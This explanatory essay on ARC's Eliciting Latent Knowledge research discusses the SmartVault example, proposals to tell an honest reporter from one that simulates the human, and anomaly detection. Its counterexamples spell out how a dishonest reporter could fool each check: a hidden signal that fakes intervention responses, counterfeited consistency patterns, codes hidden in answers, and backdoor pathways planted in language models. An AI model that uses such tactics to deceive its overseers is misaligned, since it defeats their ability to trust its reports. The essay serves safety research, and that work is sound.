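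The penalty helps only if the predictor determines whether the diamond is safe before it determines what the owner will believe. Christiano and colleagues describe a robber who reverses this order. He first rigs the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, then steals the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Suppose he rigs the camera in hour 1 and decides whether to steal in hour 6. From hour 1 the owner is certain to believe that the diamond is safe, but whether it is safe isn't determined until hour 6.

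A reporter that is penalized for each variable it reads does best to stop as soon as it can show what its answer will be. An honest reporter stops when it has shown that the diamond is there or that it is gone. A dishonest one also stops when it has shown that the owner will believe the diamond is there, so it never reads more than the honest one and sometimes reads much less. If the robber rigs the camera and then gives up, both reporters correctly answer "safe", but the honest one reads variables covering six hours and the dishonest one reads only one hour's worth. Training on perfect labels therefore favors the dishonest reporter, which will also answer "safe" when the robber rigs the camera and steals the diamond. Looking for such a shortcut takes computation too, but if the penalty for each further variable is very large, even a small chance of skipping the rest justifies a long search.

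### Restricting what the reporter can read

Several entrants to ARC's contest limited what the reporter reads in other ways. Some would penalise it for the number of variables it reads. This is plausible because reporting the diamond's position may take only a few variables, while predicting the owner's opinion may take the whole video, since a tear in any corner of the picture could reveal a thief.

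Others would train a second model, the reconstructor, to predict the observations from whatever the reporter reads, and would penalize the reporter if the reconstructor succeeds. The translator may also be penalized, because the diamond is a cause of the video and so helps to predict it. In the small vault, with the owner's probabilities, the diamond's position alone predicts what the screen shows on 99.9% of nights. So the method would have to rely on details of the footage that the honest answer doesn't determine.

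If the reporter can choose which variables to read on each input, the careful robber defeats both versions. Working out what the human will believe sometimes takes fewer variables, or variables that reveal less of the footage, than working out what is true. ARC could instead make the reporter read the same few variables every time it answers a given question. In the Game of Life, these might be the cells in one neighbourhood over a few steps. But a predictor might store its knowledge as a list of claims in an internal language, and each claim's position might depend on the order in which the predictor inferred them. No fixed set of positions would then always contain the answer, so even an honest reporter would fail.

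A third version gives many reporters different random subsets of the activations, in the hope that some subsets allow translation but not simulation. This doesn't help if the information is spread out. If translating takes any 600 of 1,000 activations and simulating takes any 50, for example, every subset large enough for translation is also large enough for simulation.

With compression, another model chooses what to discard. This compressor turns the predictor's state into a shorter summary $Z$ that suffices to answer a large set of questions $S$ but doesn't let a reconstructor recover the observations. The reporter sees only $Z$. An honest compressor would keep the facts about the diamond and drop the pixels, so a reporter that simulates the human's inference would have too little information to work from.

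In ARC's counterexample, the compressor itself simulates the human's inference. It works out which answers to $S$ the human would consider likely, given the video, and encodes them as briefly as possible. The encoding reveals nothing about the observations beyond what follows from the answers, and it repeats the human's mistakes. It can also be shorter than an honest summary, because it leaves out everything the human couldn't have known. In the small vault, the translator needs two bits to encode its four combinations of $D$ and $C$, while the simulator needs only one because it only ever gives two answers.

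It is less clear that a compressor could compute this encoding, because the naive method lists every possible world. ARC accepts that compression makes the bad reporter's task harder. In practice, ARC expects the best compressor to do something like translation in some places and something more like imitation in others.

### Rewarding answers that vary

The translator can give different answers about two nights with the same video, which the simulator never does. Some entrants therefore wanted to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers change when the predictor's state changes.

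A simulator can earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a random seed. It works out the probabilities the human would assign after seeing the video, then uses some detail of the state, such as the last digits of a wire's voltage, to draw one possible world from them. When the small vault's screen shows a diamond, 98.9% of the draws are "diamond safe, camera working", 1.0% are "diamond safe, camera faked" and 0.1% are "diamond gone, camera faked". The simulator's answers therefore depend on the predictor's state and vary between nights with identical footage. The simulator loses very little accuracy on the training labels, because its draws nearly always agree with the owner on questions where the owner is confident.

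The draws are still useless as a warning. If the owner's probabilities are right, about 1,000 of the 901,000 nights with a diamond on the screen include a theft. The reporter raises about 1,000 alarms, but only about one falls on a night with a theft.

Many of ARC's prizewinners responded by rewarding answers that are useful as well as varied. An auxiliary AI uses the reporter's answers for a task such as guessing the predictor's activations, forecasting later observations or defending the sensors against tampering. Answers drawn with a random seed contain information about the predictor's state, but recovering that information may take far more computation than the auxiliary AI has.

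The reporter can still pass information to the other AI in code. It could vary the wording of its answers, or answer arbitrarily wherever the human is unsure, using a convention that the two models learn together. Entrants proposed to prevent this by stripping out variations in wording, allowing only a few possible answers, and requiring answers to be consistent with each other. ARC replies that the reporter could still answer some questions either way without contradicting itself, such as a question about the dark side of the moon. Evaluators could avoid irrelevant questions like that one, but wherever tampering is possible, the observations also leave many relevant facts unsettled, including whether anyone has tampered. A dishonest reporter can use its answers about those facts as code. This reply assumes that such a code would take little computation. ARC considers that a substantial extra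 assumption, so it awarded these proposals prizes.

Usefulness to a person is a worse test. If we reward answers that help the owner predict later footage, the simulator does better than the translator. The simulator already has the predicted footage as input, and its answers describe a world that works as the owner expects, so an owner who reasons from them will predict well.

Another proposal would have the predictor hand over part of its work to an AI that reasons in the human model, with the reporter translating in both directions. A reporter that simulates the human's inference saves no work this way, because it has to do that inference before it can hand anything over. But the reporter could describe an imaginary room where a computer in the corner is running a calculation the predictor needs, and make the result important to what happens next, so that the other AI spends its time on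 the calculation. This exchange would be efficient even though the description has almost nothing to do with the vault.

### Letting the reporter define the intervention

Abram Demski, another prizewinner, proposed a test that uses the reporter to change the predictor. As ARC describes it, the test has five steps:

1. Take a situation and let a human question the reporter about it.
2. Choose a hypothetical of the form "what if the answer to question $Q$ had been $A$?", either at random or by asking the human.
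3. Find the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter answer $A$ to $Q$.
4. Recompute everything in the predictor that depends on what changed.
5. Put other questions to the reporter about the new state, and ask the human whether the answers are plausible.

Unlike someone writing labels, the human doesn't need to be able to detect a theft, because the theft is part of the hypothetical. The test makes most sense if the predictor is literally a Bayes net, where it is clear what depends on what.

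Suppose the vault's camera takes one picture at midnight and another at 1 a.m., and the diamond stays where it is unless somebody moves it. On a night with no theft, we look for the smallest change that makes each map answer "no" to "is the diamond in its case at midnight?" For the translator, that change is to put the diamond in a thief's bag at midnight. When we recompute what follows, the diamond is still in the bag at 1 a.m., both pictures show an empty case, and the translator's answer is "no" at both times. For the simulator, the smallest change is to edit the midnight picture. Pictures don't cause later pictures, so the 1 a.m. picture still shows the diamond, and the simulator's answers imply that the diamond left and came back. The owner would find that odd, because thieves rarely return things.

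The hypothetical has to be well chosen. When there is only one picture, as in the small vault, editing it to show an empty case makes the simulator report an ordinary theft, an answer the owner would accept. A better test is to ask "what if somebody had faked the feed?" The simulator never assigns a fake more than a 50% probability, so no edit to the picture makes it give the required answer.

ARC describes two ways for the test to fail, one of which is that the reporter may not be local. The right edit is easy to make if each answer depends on a small, fixed set of variables, but the predictor that stores a list of claims has no such set. The fact that the diamond is in its case might be spread over dozens of entries, in different places each night. The smallest edit that changes the answer might delete one entry and leave the others contradicting the new answer. An honest reporter could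 then give incoherent answers and fail the test.

The other failure is a reporter that fakes its response to the intervention. It checks a fixed part of the predictor, which ARC calls the signal. If the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates the human. If someone has changed the signal, the reporter decodes the change into a description of a hypothetical, then simulates a human who sees the same observations and answers questions about that hypothetical.

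For example, the signal could be the voltage on an unused wire. This voltage is always 0 on ordinary nights, and a 1 could mean "suppose the diamond had been gone at midnight".

| Reporter | Smallest edit | After recomputing | Midnight | 1 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | Diamond to the bag at midnight | Diamond stays in the bag, both pictures empty | gone | gone |
| Simulator | Midnight picture to an empty case | Later picture still shows the diamond | gone | in its case |
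| Simulator with a signal | Unused wire to 1 | Nothing else changes | gone | gone |

The simulator with a signal gives the same answers as the translator because the owner's model supplies the consequences of a theft. In a realistic predictor, moving the diamond might take many coordinated changes, while the wire needs only one, so the search for the smallest edit will find the wire. On every ordinary night, including nights with a faked feed, the reporter goes back to simulating the owner.

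In the equation for interventional consistency, $\omega$ matches each low-level intervention with a high-level one. When we tested the small vault, we chose the low-level interventions ourselves. This was possible only because we had named the predictor's variables. Demski's test doesn't require naming them, because it counts whatever edit changes the reporter's answer about the diamond as removing the diamond. Beckers and Halpern's definition also derives the matching from the map, but it then requires consistency for every allowed intervention. Demski's test checks only one edit for each hypothetical, and a dishonest reporter's answers can determine which edit that is. If we moved the diamond ourselves on a night with a faked feed, the reporter with the signal would still answer "in its case" and fail. But to move it, we would have to know which of the predictor's variables represents the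 diamond.

We could penalise edits that always land in the same place, or add random noise to the predictor's state to remove the signal. But the reporter could repeat the signal in many scattered places, and enough noise to remove it might also disturb variables the translator needs. If one reporter made the edit and another answered the questions, they would need a shared code to pass the signal, but two reporters from similar training runs might well have one.

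### Edits that put a network in an unnatural state

The signal is an extreme version of a problem in interpretability research on ordinary networks. Researchers change a network's internal state, observe the output, and infer how the network normally works. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) question whether the network could reach the changed states by itself.

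Geometry suggests that swapping neuron values between inputs often produces states outside the model's natural distribution. Suppose the natural states of two neurons fill a disc of radius $r$, and two inputs put the state at $(r,0)$ and $(0,r)$ relative to the centre. Combining the first coordinate of the first state with the second coordinate of the second gives $(r,r)$, which is outside the disc because it is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. Enough swaps will produce such a state for any shape except a box aligned with the axes. Grant and colleagues also measured three common methods on real models, including trained interchange interventions, and found that all three moved the states further from the natural distribution than ordinary variation would.

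Some of these departures are harmless because they don't affect the rest of the network. Others activate what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after an intervention. They built a small circuit with three units that assigns an input to class A if the units' total activity is positive. The third unit is inactive for every natural input. A standard intervention adds the average difference between the classes to an input from class B, which should change the circuit's answer to A. For one of the two class-B inputs, the answer changes to A, but the third unit supplies all of the activity. A researcher who saw only the output would think the intervention had worked.

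The pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extension of the same circuit, the edited input is still classified as A in some contexts but as a third class, C, in others, even though those contexts alone would not have produced C. Finding every such case would require testing every context.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) gives a more reassuring example, from experiments on how the language model Gemma 3 states its confidence. The researchers compared three kinds of intervention with the natural variation across 3,000 trials, and concluded that the edited states stayed within it. Edits at the position that controls stated confidence and at the next position also moved the states about equally far, but had very different effects on confidence. These results are good evidence that not just any disruption would have had the same effect, but weaker evidence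 against a hidden pathway, which a small and specific change might activate.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance from natural states reveals hidden pathways. They planted pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they didn't change the models' behaviour. Switching the pathways off showed exactly which interventions had depended on them. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that", and another was to make a verb agree with its subject.

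Distance from natural states was a poor way to identify the genuine interventions. On the pronoun task, successful interventions that relied on a planted pathway were usually closer to natural states than the genuine ones. Two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at telling them apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking edit can change the decision through a planted pathway, while changing the decision through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger edit. ARC expects the smallest edit to be the fake one for the same reason.

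Liu and Chen also examined distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction in the network's activations so that swapping values along it produces the desired answers. When planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, the method relied mainly on them for 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task. When each neuron had to stay in its normal range, it did so for 6% to 25%. The reliance was weaker on verb agreement, and in GPT-2, the smallest model, it was at most 7%. They also barred the search from the part of the network's state that contained the genuine signal. The search should then have failed, but with the more visible pathways it still succeeded on 8% to 26% of pronoun examples, mostly through the planted pathways.

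A penalty on unnatural activity in later layers helped in GPT-2, the only model it was tested on. On the pronoun task, it cut the share of the search's successes that relied on the more visible pathways from nearly all to under 5%, and lowered the search's success rate by 6 to 11 percentage points. But when the search could not use the genuine signal, at least 92% of its remaining successes still came from planted pathways.

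Their best detector also uses later layers. It reruns the network with each later neuron held within the range it has in natural runs with the same output, and measures how much of the decision disappears. The detector scored 0.82 or better when single neurons left their normal range. When only the combination of values was unusual, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. A more elaborate version did better on most of those tasks, but it was no better than chance on pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B, one of the two largest models.

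Experiments with planted pathways don't measure how often such pathways arise naturally. When Liu and Chen ran the detector on the unmodified models, it flagged at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions. Restricted searches in Qwen2.5-7B were the exception, with some versions of the test flagging about 30% of their successes on verb agreement. These are only candidates, because nobody knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model. In the models with planted pathways, the detector caught 80% to 94% of the cases where single neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% of those where every neuron stayed within it. It would probably miss a reporter whose signal was hidden in an unusual combination of ordinary values.

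## Consistency across situations and the reasons behind it

In Demski's test, a builder edits the predictor's state on one night and checks whether the reporter's answers still make sense. The builder can also run the unedited predictor on many nights and look for patterns in the answers. The human simulator works out the most convincing answer for each night separately, so each answer can look reasonable while the answers together form a pattern that no real vault would produce.

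### A correlation that only simulation produces

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a robber who always tries to take the diamond. Normally the SmartVault has a 1% chance of stopping him and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. Some plans have an innocuous-looking property, $X$, such as reading the same memory location over and over, which can corrupt nearby memory as a first step towards corrupting the camera. On nights with $X$, the predictor therefore puts the chance of tampering at 49%, while the human, who can notice $X$ but doesn't understand its significance, leaves it at 1%. Both put the chance of stopping the robber at 1%.

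The diamond looks safe if the vault stops the robber or tampers with the sensors. If those two events are independent, the predictor and the human give the following probabilities that it looks safe on a night with $X$:

$$P_{AI}=1-0.99\times 0.51=0.4951,\qquad P_H=1-0.99\times 0.99=0.0199.$$

Christiano and colleagues round these to 50% and 2%.

The translator passes on the predictor's probabilities, while the simulator starts from the video. If the diamond has visibly gone, the simulator reports neither tampering nor a successful defence. If the diamond looks safe, the human's model assigns each a probability of $0.01/0.0199$, or 50.3%, and both together $0.0001/0.0199$, or 0.5%. To get the simulator's average figures for all nights with $X$, we multiply these by 0.4951, the share of those nights on which the diamond looks safe.

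| | Translator, all nights with $X$ | Simulator, if the diamond looks safe | Simulator, all nights with $X$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 50.3% | 24.9% |
| Successful defence | 1% | 50.3% | 24.9% |
| Both | 0.49% | 0.50% | 0.25% |
| Both, if independent | 0.49% | | 6.2% |

Christiano and colleagues put the simulator's figure for each event at 25% and its figure for both together at 0.5%. The 0.5% seems to apply only when the diamond looks safe, while the 25% figures cover all nights with $X$, so the comparable figure for both events is about 0.25%. The discrepancy doesn't affect their argument, because independent events with these frequencies would coincide on about 6% of the nights. The simulator's answers therefore imply a strong negative correlation, while the translator's imply none.

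The correlation appears because the human has two rival explanations for a safe-looking diamond, and either one makes the other unnecessary. Its size depends on how badly the human misjudges the video. Let $r=P_{AI}/P_H$, which is about 24.9 here. If the human gives tampering probability $t$ and a successful defence probability $s$, and treats them as independent, the simulator reports them with probabilities $rt$ and $rs$, and both together with probability $rts$. The covariance is therefore

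$$rts-(rt)(rs)=rts\,(1-r).$$

This is zero if the human predicts the video as well as the predictor does. It is negative if the diamond looks safe more often than the human expects, and positive if it looks safe less often.

To design a penalty, a builder can have the reporter answer four yes-or-no questions on many nights: whether the plan has $X$, whether anyone tampered, whether the diamond is safe, and whether it looks safe. The frequencies of the sixteen combinations of answers show whether the human over- or underestimates how often the diamond looks safe given $X$. The builder then penalises correlations in the direction that simulating the human's inference would produce.

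Christiano and colleagues note that the real events might not be independent, since a vault may have the resources for only one of them. If both models rule out doing the two together, the translator also reports a negative correlation, but its coefficient is about −0.10, compared with about −0.33 for the simulator. The penalty therefore must account for the size of a correlation as well as its sign.

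### Counterfeiting the pattern

A bad reporter can start with the simulator's answers and adjust them. It looks for a property of the current plan that would make simulation produce a suspicious correlation between two other facts. It then changes its answers about those facts to cancel the correlation, while keeping the answers compatible with the video. If it does this for enough properties, the reduction in its consistency penalty can outweigh any accuracy it loses.

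To remove the correlation in the example, the reporter needs to say "both" more often. If it keeps reporting tampering and successful defences equally often, the correlation disappears when it reports each on 28.9% of nights with $X$ and both on 8.4%, or about one in six of the nights when the diamond looks safe. The human is evenly split about what happened on those nights, so probably few of them have a confident label that the change could contradict. The answers then look independent, but they still don't show which nights involved tampering, and the reported number of successful defences is 29 times the true number.

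Most of this work depends only on the human's model, so the compute it needs doesn't grow with the predictor's size. But finding out directly which way the human misjudges the video requires running the predictor on several plans with $X$, which takes a lot of compute if the predictor is huge.

A model of intermediate size would avoid this computation. Christiano and colleagues suppose that the human's net has size $N$, the intermediate model $2N$ and the predictor $10^{12}N$. The intermediate model only needs to be accurate enough to detect the human's mistakes, and the mistakes it finds are likely to be real. If the computation per run is proportional to a model's size, a million runs of the intermediate model take computation proportional to $2\times10^6N$, or two millionths of that for one run of the predictor.

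A dishonest reporter could also get a lower penalty than the translator. If it overcorrects, so that its correlations point the opposite way, it would look more consistent than an honest one. Ideally the translator would get the lowest possible penalty, but this is hard to arrange when the human's own model has systematic errors. Christiano and colleagues have "very little idea" whether this problem is fatal to the approach.

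More varied checks might make counterfeiting harder. Christiano and colleagues compare this to interactive proofs, in which a verifier with little computing power questions a powerful prover who may be lying. A single prover can work out the most convincing reply with a manageable amount of memory. Two provers who can't communicate have to give consistent answers without knowing what the verifier has asked the other, and working out such answers may be infeasible even in exponential time. Honesty is then the best strategy for a much wider range of claims. A reporter that doesn't know which other nights the human will compare with this one faces a similar difficulty.

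Christiano and colleagues still suspect that some cheating strategy always exists, because otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. People usually also need a preference for simple models that have worked before to choose between consistent stories. The cheating strategy might also take little computation, since the checks depend mostly on the human's model. But they call this argument "very far from watertight" and think some check might give the translator a large advantage in computing time.

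### Similar worlds, successive moments and useful answers

Sam Marks, one of ARC's prizewinners, proposed comparing nights that are almost the same. ARC describes a robber who raises a screen in front of the camera, and the screen plays a film of the room with the diamond in it. The first attempt takes one second, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. The camera still records the ninth, which takes about four thousandths of a second, but the tenth takes about two thousandths and fits between two frames.

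Across ten nearly identical thefts, the translator reports a theft every time, but the simulator reports nine thefts and then a safe diamond. The simulator's answer changes because it reasons backwards from the video to the world. Even if small changes in the world always make small changes in the video, a small change in the video can greatly change what the human infers. So we could penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's state changes only a little.

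However, the predictor's state may not represent similar worlds in similar ways. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes the state but can reverse the facts. The translator's answers then have to change abruptly, and a simulator's may be smoother. We could require the predictor to learn a state from which the observations, or the next moment, follow continuously, but such a representation may not exist. Even in ordinary physics, a tiny difference in momentum can decide whether a ball rolls over a hill or comes back, and so where it is a few seconds later. ARC has found no definition of continuity that avoids these problems and favours the translator.

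Another check compares successive moments. Let $f$ be the map, $z$ the predictor's state, and $n_P$ and $n_H$ the functions that take the predictor's model and the human's model one step forward. Ideally, translating and then stepping forward should give about the same result as stepping forward and then translating:

$$f\big(n_P(z)\big)\approx n_H\big(f(z)\big).$$

This is close to de Blanc's criterion and has the same weakness. Suppose a thief takes the diamond at half past midnight and leaves a recording running. The translator reports that the diamond is in its case at midnight and in a bag at one o'clock, but in the owner's model an object in a case stays there. The simulator reports that it is in the case both times, as the owner's model predicts. Only the translator is penalized, because it reported the theft.

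Comparing frequencies over many nights is fairer, because an occasional surprise then counts little against the reporter. Christiano and colleagues describe the simplest form of consistency this way, as agreement with conditional probabilities that the human approximately knows, such as the chance that a block stays put from one moment to the next. If the owner knows that one diamond in ten disappears, a reporter that never mentions a theft looks suspicious. But the owner may not know the true rate of thefts that leave no trace. The check has to tolerate the owner's mistakes about such rates without becoming so loose that any reporter passes, and Christiano and colleagues don't know how to set it up in general.

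The usefulness of the answers to another AI could also serve as a check, but the reporter can hide a code in answers about which the human is unsure. In the correlation example, such a code can carry much more information than honest answers. On nights with $X$ when the diamond looks safe, the human gives tampering a probability of about one half, so a reporter can use its answer to send nearly one bit without seeming unreasonable. An honest answer carries only about 0.08 bits, because the true answer is "yes" on 99% of those nights.

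Some entrants wanted to train several reporters and keep those that agree with each other. This can help only if some of them already translate. If training favours a particular kind of simulator, most of the reporters will be simulators of that kind, and they will be kept because they agree.

### Why an answer is consistent

We could ask why a reporter is consistent, rather than whether it is. Suppose the human expects that a diamond in the room now will probably still be there a minute later. A good predictor must contain some structure that keeps the diamond in place in its model of the world, and the translator is consistent because its answers reflect that structure. The simulator is consistent because it searches for a story that fits the human's expectations, and because the video contains the patterns the human expects. A reporter with a cleverer strategy for passing the checks would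 be consistent because it reasons about what the training process rewards.

Christiano and colleagues considered this their most exciting approach in 2021, though they conceded it was vague. They think of a reason as a way of verifying that the reporter is probably consistent. The crudest way is to run everything on many inputs and check whether the reporter is consistent. There might be a much shorter way if one neuron represents the diamond at ten minutes past, another at eleven minutes past, and a large weight connects them. We would also need to know which values those neurons typically take, which may also need verifying.

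One suggestion for using reasons in training is to prefer reporters whose consistency has a simple reason, which would refine the penalties on computing time. The translator's reason may consist of a few local connections, while the simulator's reason has to cover both why the predictor produces the right patterns in the video and how inference turns those patterns into a consistent story. Another suggestion is to prefer reasons that depend on the predictor and not the reporter, although nobody has defined this precisely.

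One approach treats consistency as evidence for the hypothesis $H$ that the predictor and the human are reasoning about the same reality, and that the reporter matches the parts of their models that refer to the same things. We compare how likely we would be to find a given reason for the reporter's consistency if $H$ were true with how likely we would be to find it for a random reporter. If $H$ starts with odds of one in a million, a reason ten million times more likely under $H$ would raise the odds to ten to one. The simulator's consistency would be weak evidence for $H$, because the simulator searches for consistent stories and would look consistent whether or not $H$ was true.

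### From reasons to anomalies

Over the following year, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) moved almost entirely to this approach and made it more specific. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts with a set of nights on which nobody tampered with the sensors and the predictor forecasts that the diamond will stay on screen. Researchers would find an explanation, $\pi$, of how the predictor's calculations produce this forecast. On a new night when the diamond appears safe, they would test whether $\pi$ still applies. If the forecast arises in some other way, they would treat the plan as suspect.

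For example, $\pi$ might be that the camera picks up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The picture stays the same, but only because the robber built something that reflects light in the same way. Even an atom-by-atom replica wouldn't satisfy $\pi$. The atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but here the robber caused an enormous disturbance and carefully arranged it to leave no trace.

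The plan needs a definition of "explanation". Nobody expects to prove that a complicated simulation of physics keeps diamonds in place, so ARC is looking for heuristic arguments, which are weaker than proofs. These arguments start from the presumption that quantities are unrelated until someone points out a connection, and later evidence can overturn them. In an interview with Mark Xu, a co-author of ARC's original report, Filan (2023) introduced this work as an attempt to formalize heuristic reasoning in mathematics, in the hope of using it to define a mechanistic anomaly.

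The plan also has to deal with forecasts that have several reasons. The researchers don't know which reasons are bad, but they may know that bad ones account for at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training nights on which the diamond appears safe. They consider every set of reasons that accounts for at least $1-\varepsilon$ of those nights. If any such set fails to explain the new night, they flag it. Take $\varepsilon=0.5\%$ and two invented training sets:

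| Why the diamond appears safe | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 98.0% | 99.7% |
| A clever defence stops the thief | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Somebody tampers with the sensors | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| New nights that the method flags | tampering | tampering and clever defences |

In set A, the first two reasons cover 99.8% of the nights, so tampering may be bad, but without the defences too many nights would be uncovered. In set B, the first reason is enough, so the method treats clever defences and tampering as equally suspect. This is a serious problem because people want a powerful AI to find defences nobody has used before.

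ARC's tentative solution uses a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. Whether nobody tries to steal the diamond or the vault stops a thief in a new way, the diamond is safe, and that explains both the picture and the plate's reading. Tampering affects the sensors without depending on the diamond being safe. The researchers would look for an explanation that still covers the training nights and accounts for each sensor separately on the new night, but accounts for as little as possible of the agreement between them. After a clever defence, any such explanation has to include the diamond, which also explains the agreement. After tampering, the explanation can account for each sensor through the tampering and leave their agreement unexplained, so the method flags the plan. Whether this works depends on how "explanation" is defined, and ARC put the idea aside until it had a better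 definition.

### Tests, objections and ARC's current work

Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, tried to build detectors for language models. Their *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of their new methods, which estimate how internal parts of a model affect its output, consistently beat simpler ones that use only the model's activations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) compared many detectors on models with planted quirks and found that they could work very well on some tasks. These results are useful for flagging unusual inputs, but ARC's plan needs a detector that can distinguish unusual inputs the model handles normally from inputs it handles abnormally.

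In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for a little over a year, explains why he became sceptical of its agenda. One post in that series, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, describes a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to grab a diamond. The vault's AI responds with a new defence, shooting them down with its own swarm, and the diamond falls back into place. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any method would recognise this as the diamond being safe for the usual reason while still flagging tampering as unusual. He expects false alarms whenever a robber brings a slightly different drill. Others at ARC expected them only in stranger cases, but he doubts that the disagreement means much when nobody knows what the algorithm would look like.

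He also describes a later proposal, based on the idea that tampering is fragile. If we delete half the steps of an honest defence, the diamond may disappear, but the cameras will all show that it is gone. If we do the same to a tampering plan, one camera may show a diamond and another an empty case. So we could search for a subset of the plan's steps for which the predictor forecasts contradictory pictures.

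Matolcsi thinks this is clever but sees several difficulties. A plan with thirty steps has more than a billion subsets, although he expects that a good search could handle them. If an AI hires people to tamper with every camera, there is no half-finished plan to find, because they either do the job or they don't. Deleting parts of the explanation instead of steps of the plan might solve this, but it is unclear what should happen if we delete a fact such as "gravity is constant", which an honest defence also relies on. An honest AI that defends all the cameras against a robber will also fail the test, because carrying out only half of its defence would leave half the cameras showing false pictures.

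ARC also studied an easier case, in which a slow, trusted model defines the right answer and the task is to detect when a fast, untrusted model is about to answer differently, without running the slow one. ARC hoped to match parts of the two models' reasoning, which is close to the problem of finding an abstraction map. Matolcsi compares a strong chess program with an exhaustive search of every possible game. They often choose the same move, but he can't imagine which parts of the program's network would correspond to parts of the search. If he is right, having a trusted source of answers doesn't make an abstraction map much easier to find.

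The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since moved towards estimating how a network behaves on average from its weights, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an outside summary, describes the aim as predictions that are certifiably at least as accurate as sampling. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's personal account, explains how this differs from sampling with an example from number theory. Each whole number up to $2^{30}$ scores $+1$ if it has an even number of prime factors and $-1$ if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score.

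Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to 40. Sampling estimates the average as $40/1000=0.04$, because it assumes that the other numbers are similar. The heuristic method assumes that each unchecked number is equally likely to score $+1$ or $-1$, whatever the others score, so it estimates the average over all $2^{30}$ numbers as $40/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000004. This estimate could be badly wrong if the scores have hidden structure, which someone would then have to find and add to the argument. For neural networks, ARC hopes to find such structure by watching training as it happens, because the finished weights might be too scrambled to interpret, like the simulator in its earlier counterexample.

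This account lists anomaly detection as an optional ingredient of ARC's plan. Its author writes that the hope sounds sensible in English, but nobody has stated it as a well-defined mathematical conjecture or provided serious evidence for it. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but the work is mostly "on the back burner" while ARC tries to understand why models achieve low loss.

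## When the human's concepts or model are wrong

In the small vault, the translator passed every causal test because the owner's model has sound causal links, even though it leaves out a lot. Real people also believe in causal links that don't exist, and some of their concepts match nothing in the world. In those cases, it is less clear what a faithful map should return.

### Missing evidence, bad reasoning and false models

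An AI may know more than the person questioning it because it observes more, reasons better, or has a better model of the world. Friedl and colleagues mention all three, and each corresponds to a way the person can be wrong.

Their example of missing evidence is Neptune. Astronomers inferred the planet's existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but their estimate of its position was off by one degree until Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in September 1846. In bad reasoning, the person has the evidence and a sound model but draws the wrong conclusion, as when the observer checks only three of the hundred weaknesses in the vault's camera software and misses the one the attacker used. Friedl and colleagues set this kind of error aside by assuming that everyone makes the best possible use of their model.

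Translation removes the errors caused by missing evidence and by bad reasoning, as long as the predictor has worked out the truth. The translator takes the diamond's position from the predictor, so its answer doesn't depend on what the owner saw or how carefully they thought about it. A simulator needs more cameras to fix the first error and better inference to fix the second.

If the human's model is false, translation may not have a clear target. Christiano's post *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* assumes that the human's model is rich enough for an intended map to make sense. A model can fail to meet this condition because it contains a false causal link or a variable that corresponds to nothing.

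### A false belief about a seal

Suppose the vault's case is opaque, and the owner's only evidence is a camera pointed at a wax seal on the lid. The owner believes removing the diamond always breaks the seal and nothing else ordinarily does, so in the owner's model $B=1-D$, where $B$ is 1 if the seal is broken. In fact, a thief can cut through the bottom of the case and leave the seal intact. Over 1,000 nights, thieves take the diamond through the lid on 75 and through the bottom on 25.

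| What happens | Nights | Translator $(D,B)$ | Simulator $(D,B)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 900 | (1,0) | (1,0) |
| Theft through the lid | 75 | (0,1) | (0,1) |
| Theft through the bottom | 25 | **(0,0)** | (1,0) |

On the last 25 nights the diamond is gone and the seal is intact, a combination the owner's equation rules out. Any map that reports both the diamond and the seal correctly must give answers that violate the equation on those nights. The simulator's answers never violate it, because the simulator uses that equation to infer $D$ from the seal. If we scored the maps by how often their answers fit the owner's model, the simulator would get 100% and the translator 97.5%.

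$D$ is still clear despite the false link, since the diamond is either in the case or it isn't. But the owner can no longer rely on their model to check the map. An owner who trusts the equation might even conclude from the translator's answers that the reporter is broken.

One reply is to tolerate a certain amount of disagreement. A tolerance of 3% would accept the translator here, but it would accept the simulator too. Interventions do more to separate them. Starting from a quiet night, we can compare each map with what the owner's model implies:

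| Intervention | Owner's model | Translator | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the diamond through the lid | (0,1) | (0,1) | (0,1) |
| Take the diamond through the bottom | (0,1) | **(0,0)** | **(1,0)** |
| Break the seal and leave the diamond | (1,1) | (1,1) | **(0,1)** |

The translator matches two of the three and the simulator matches one. The ranking depends on which tests we choose, because the maps would tie if we tried only thefts.

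### One value with several effects

The owner's equation fails because $D=0$ covers two kinds of theft with different effects on the seal. Xia and Bareinboim (2025) study the general case in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*. Most definitions of causal abstraction rely on what the paper calls the abstract invariance condition, which forbids a map from giving two detailed values the same abstract value if their later effects differ. The earlier example of total cholesterol violates this condition.

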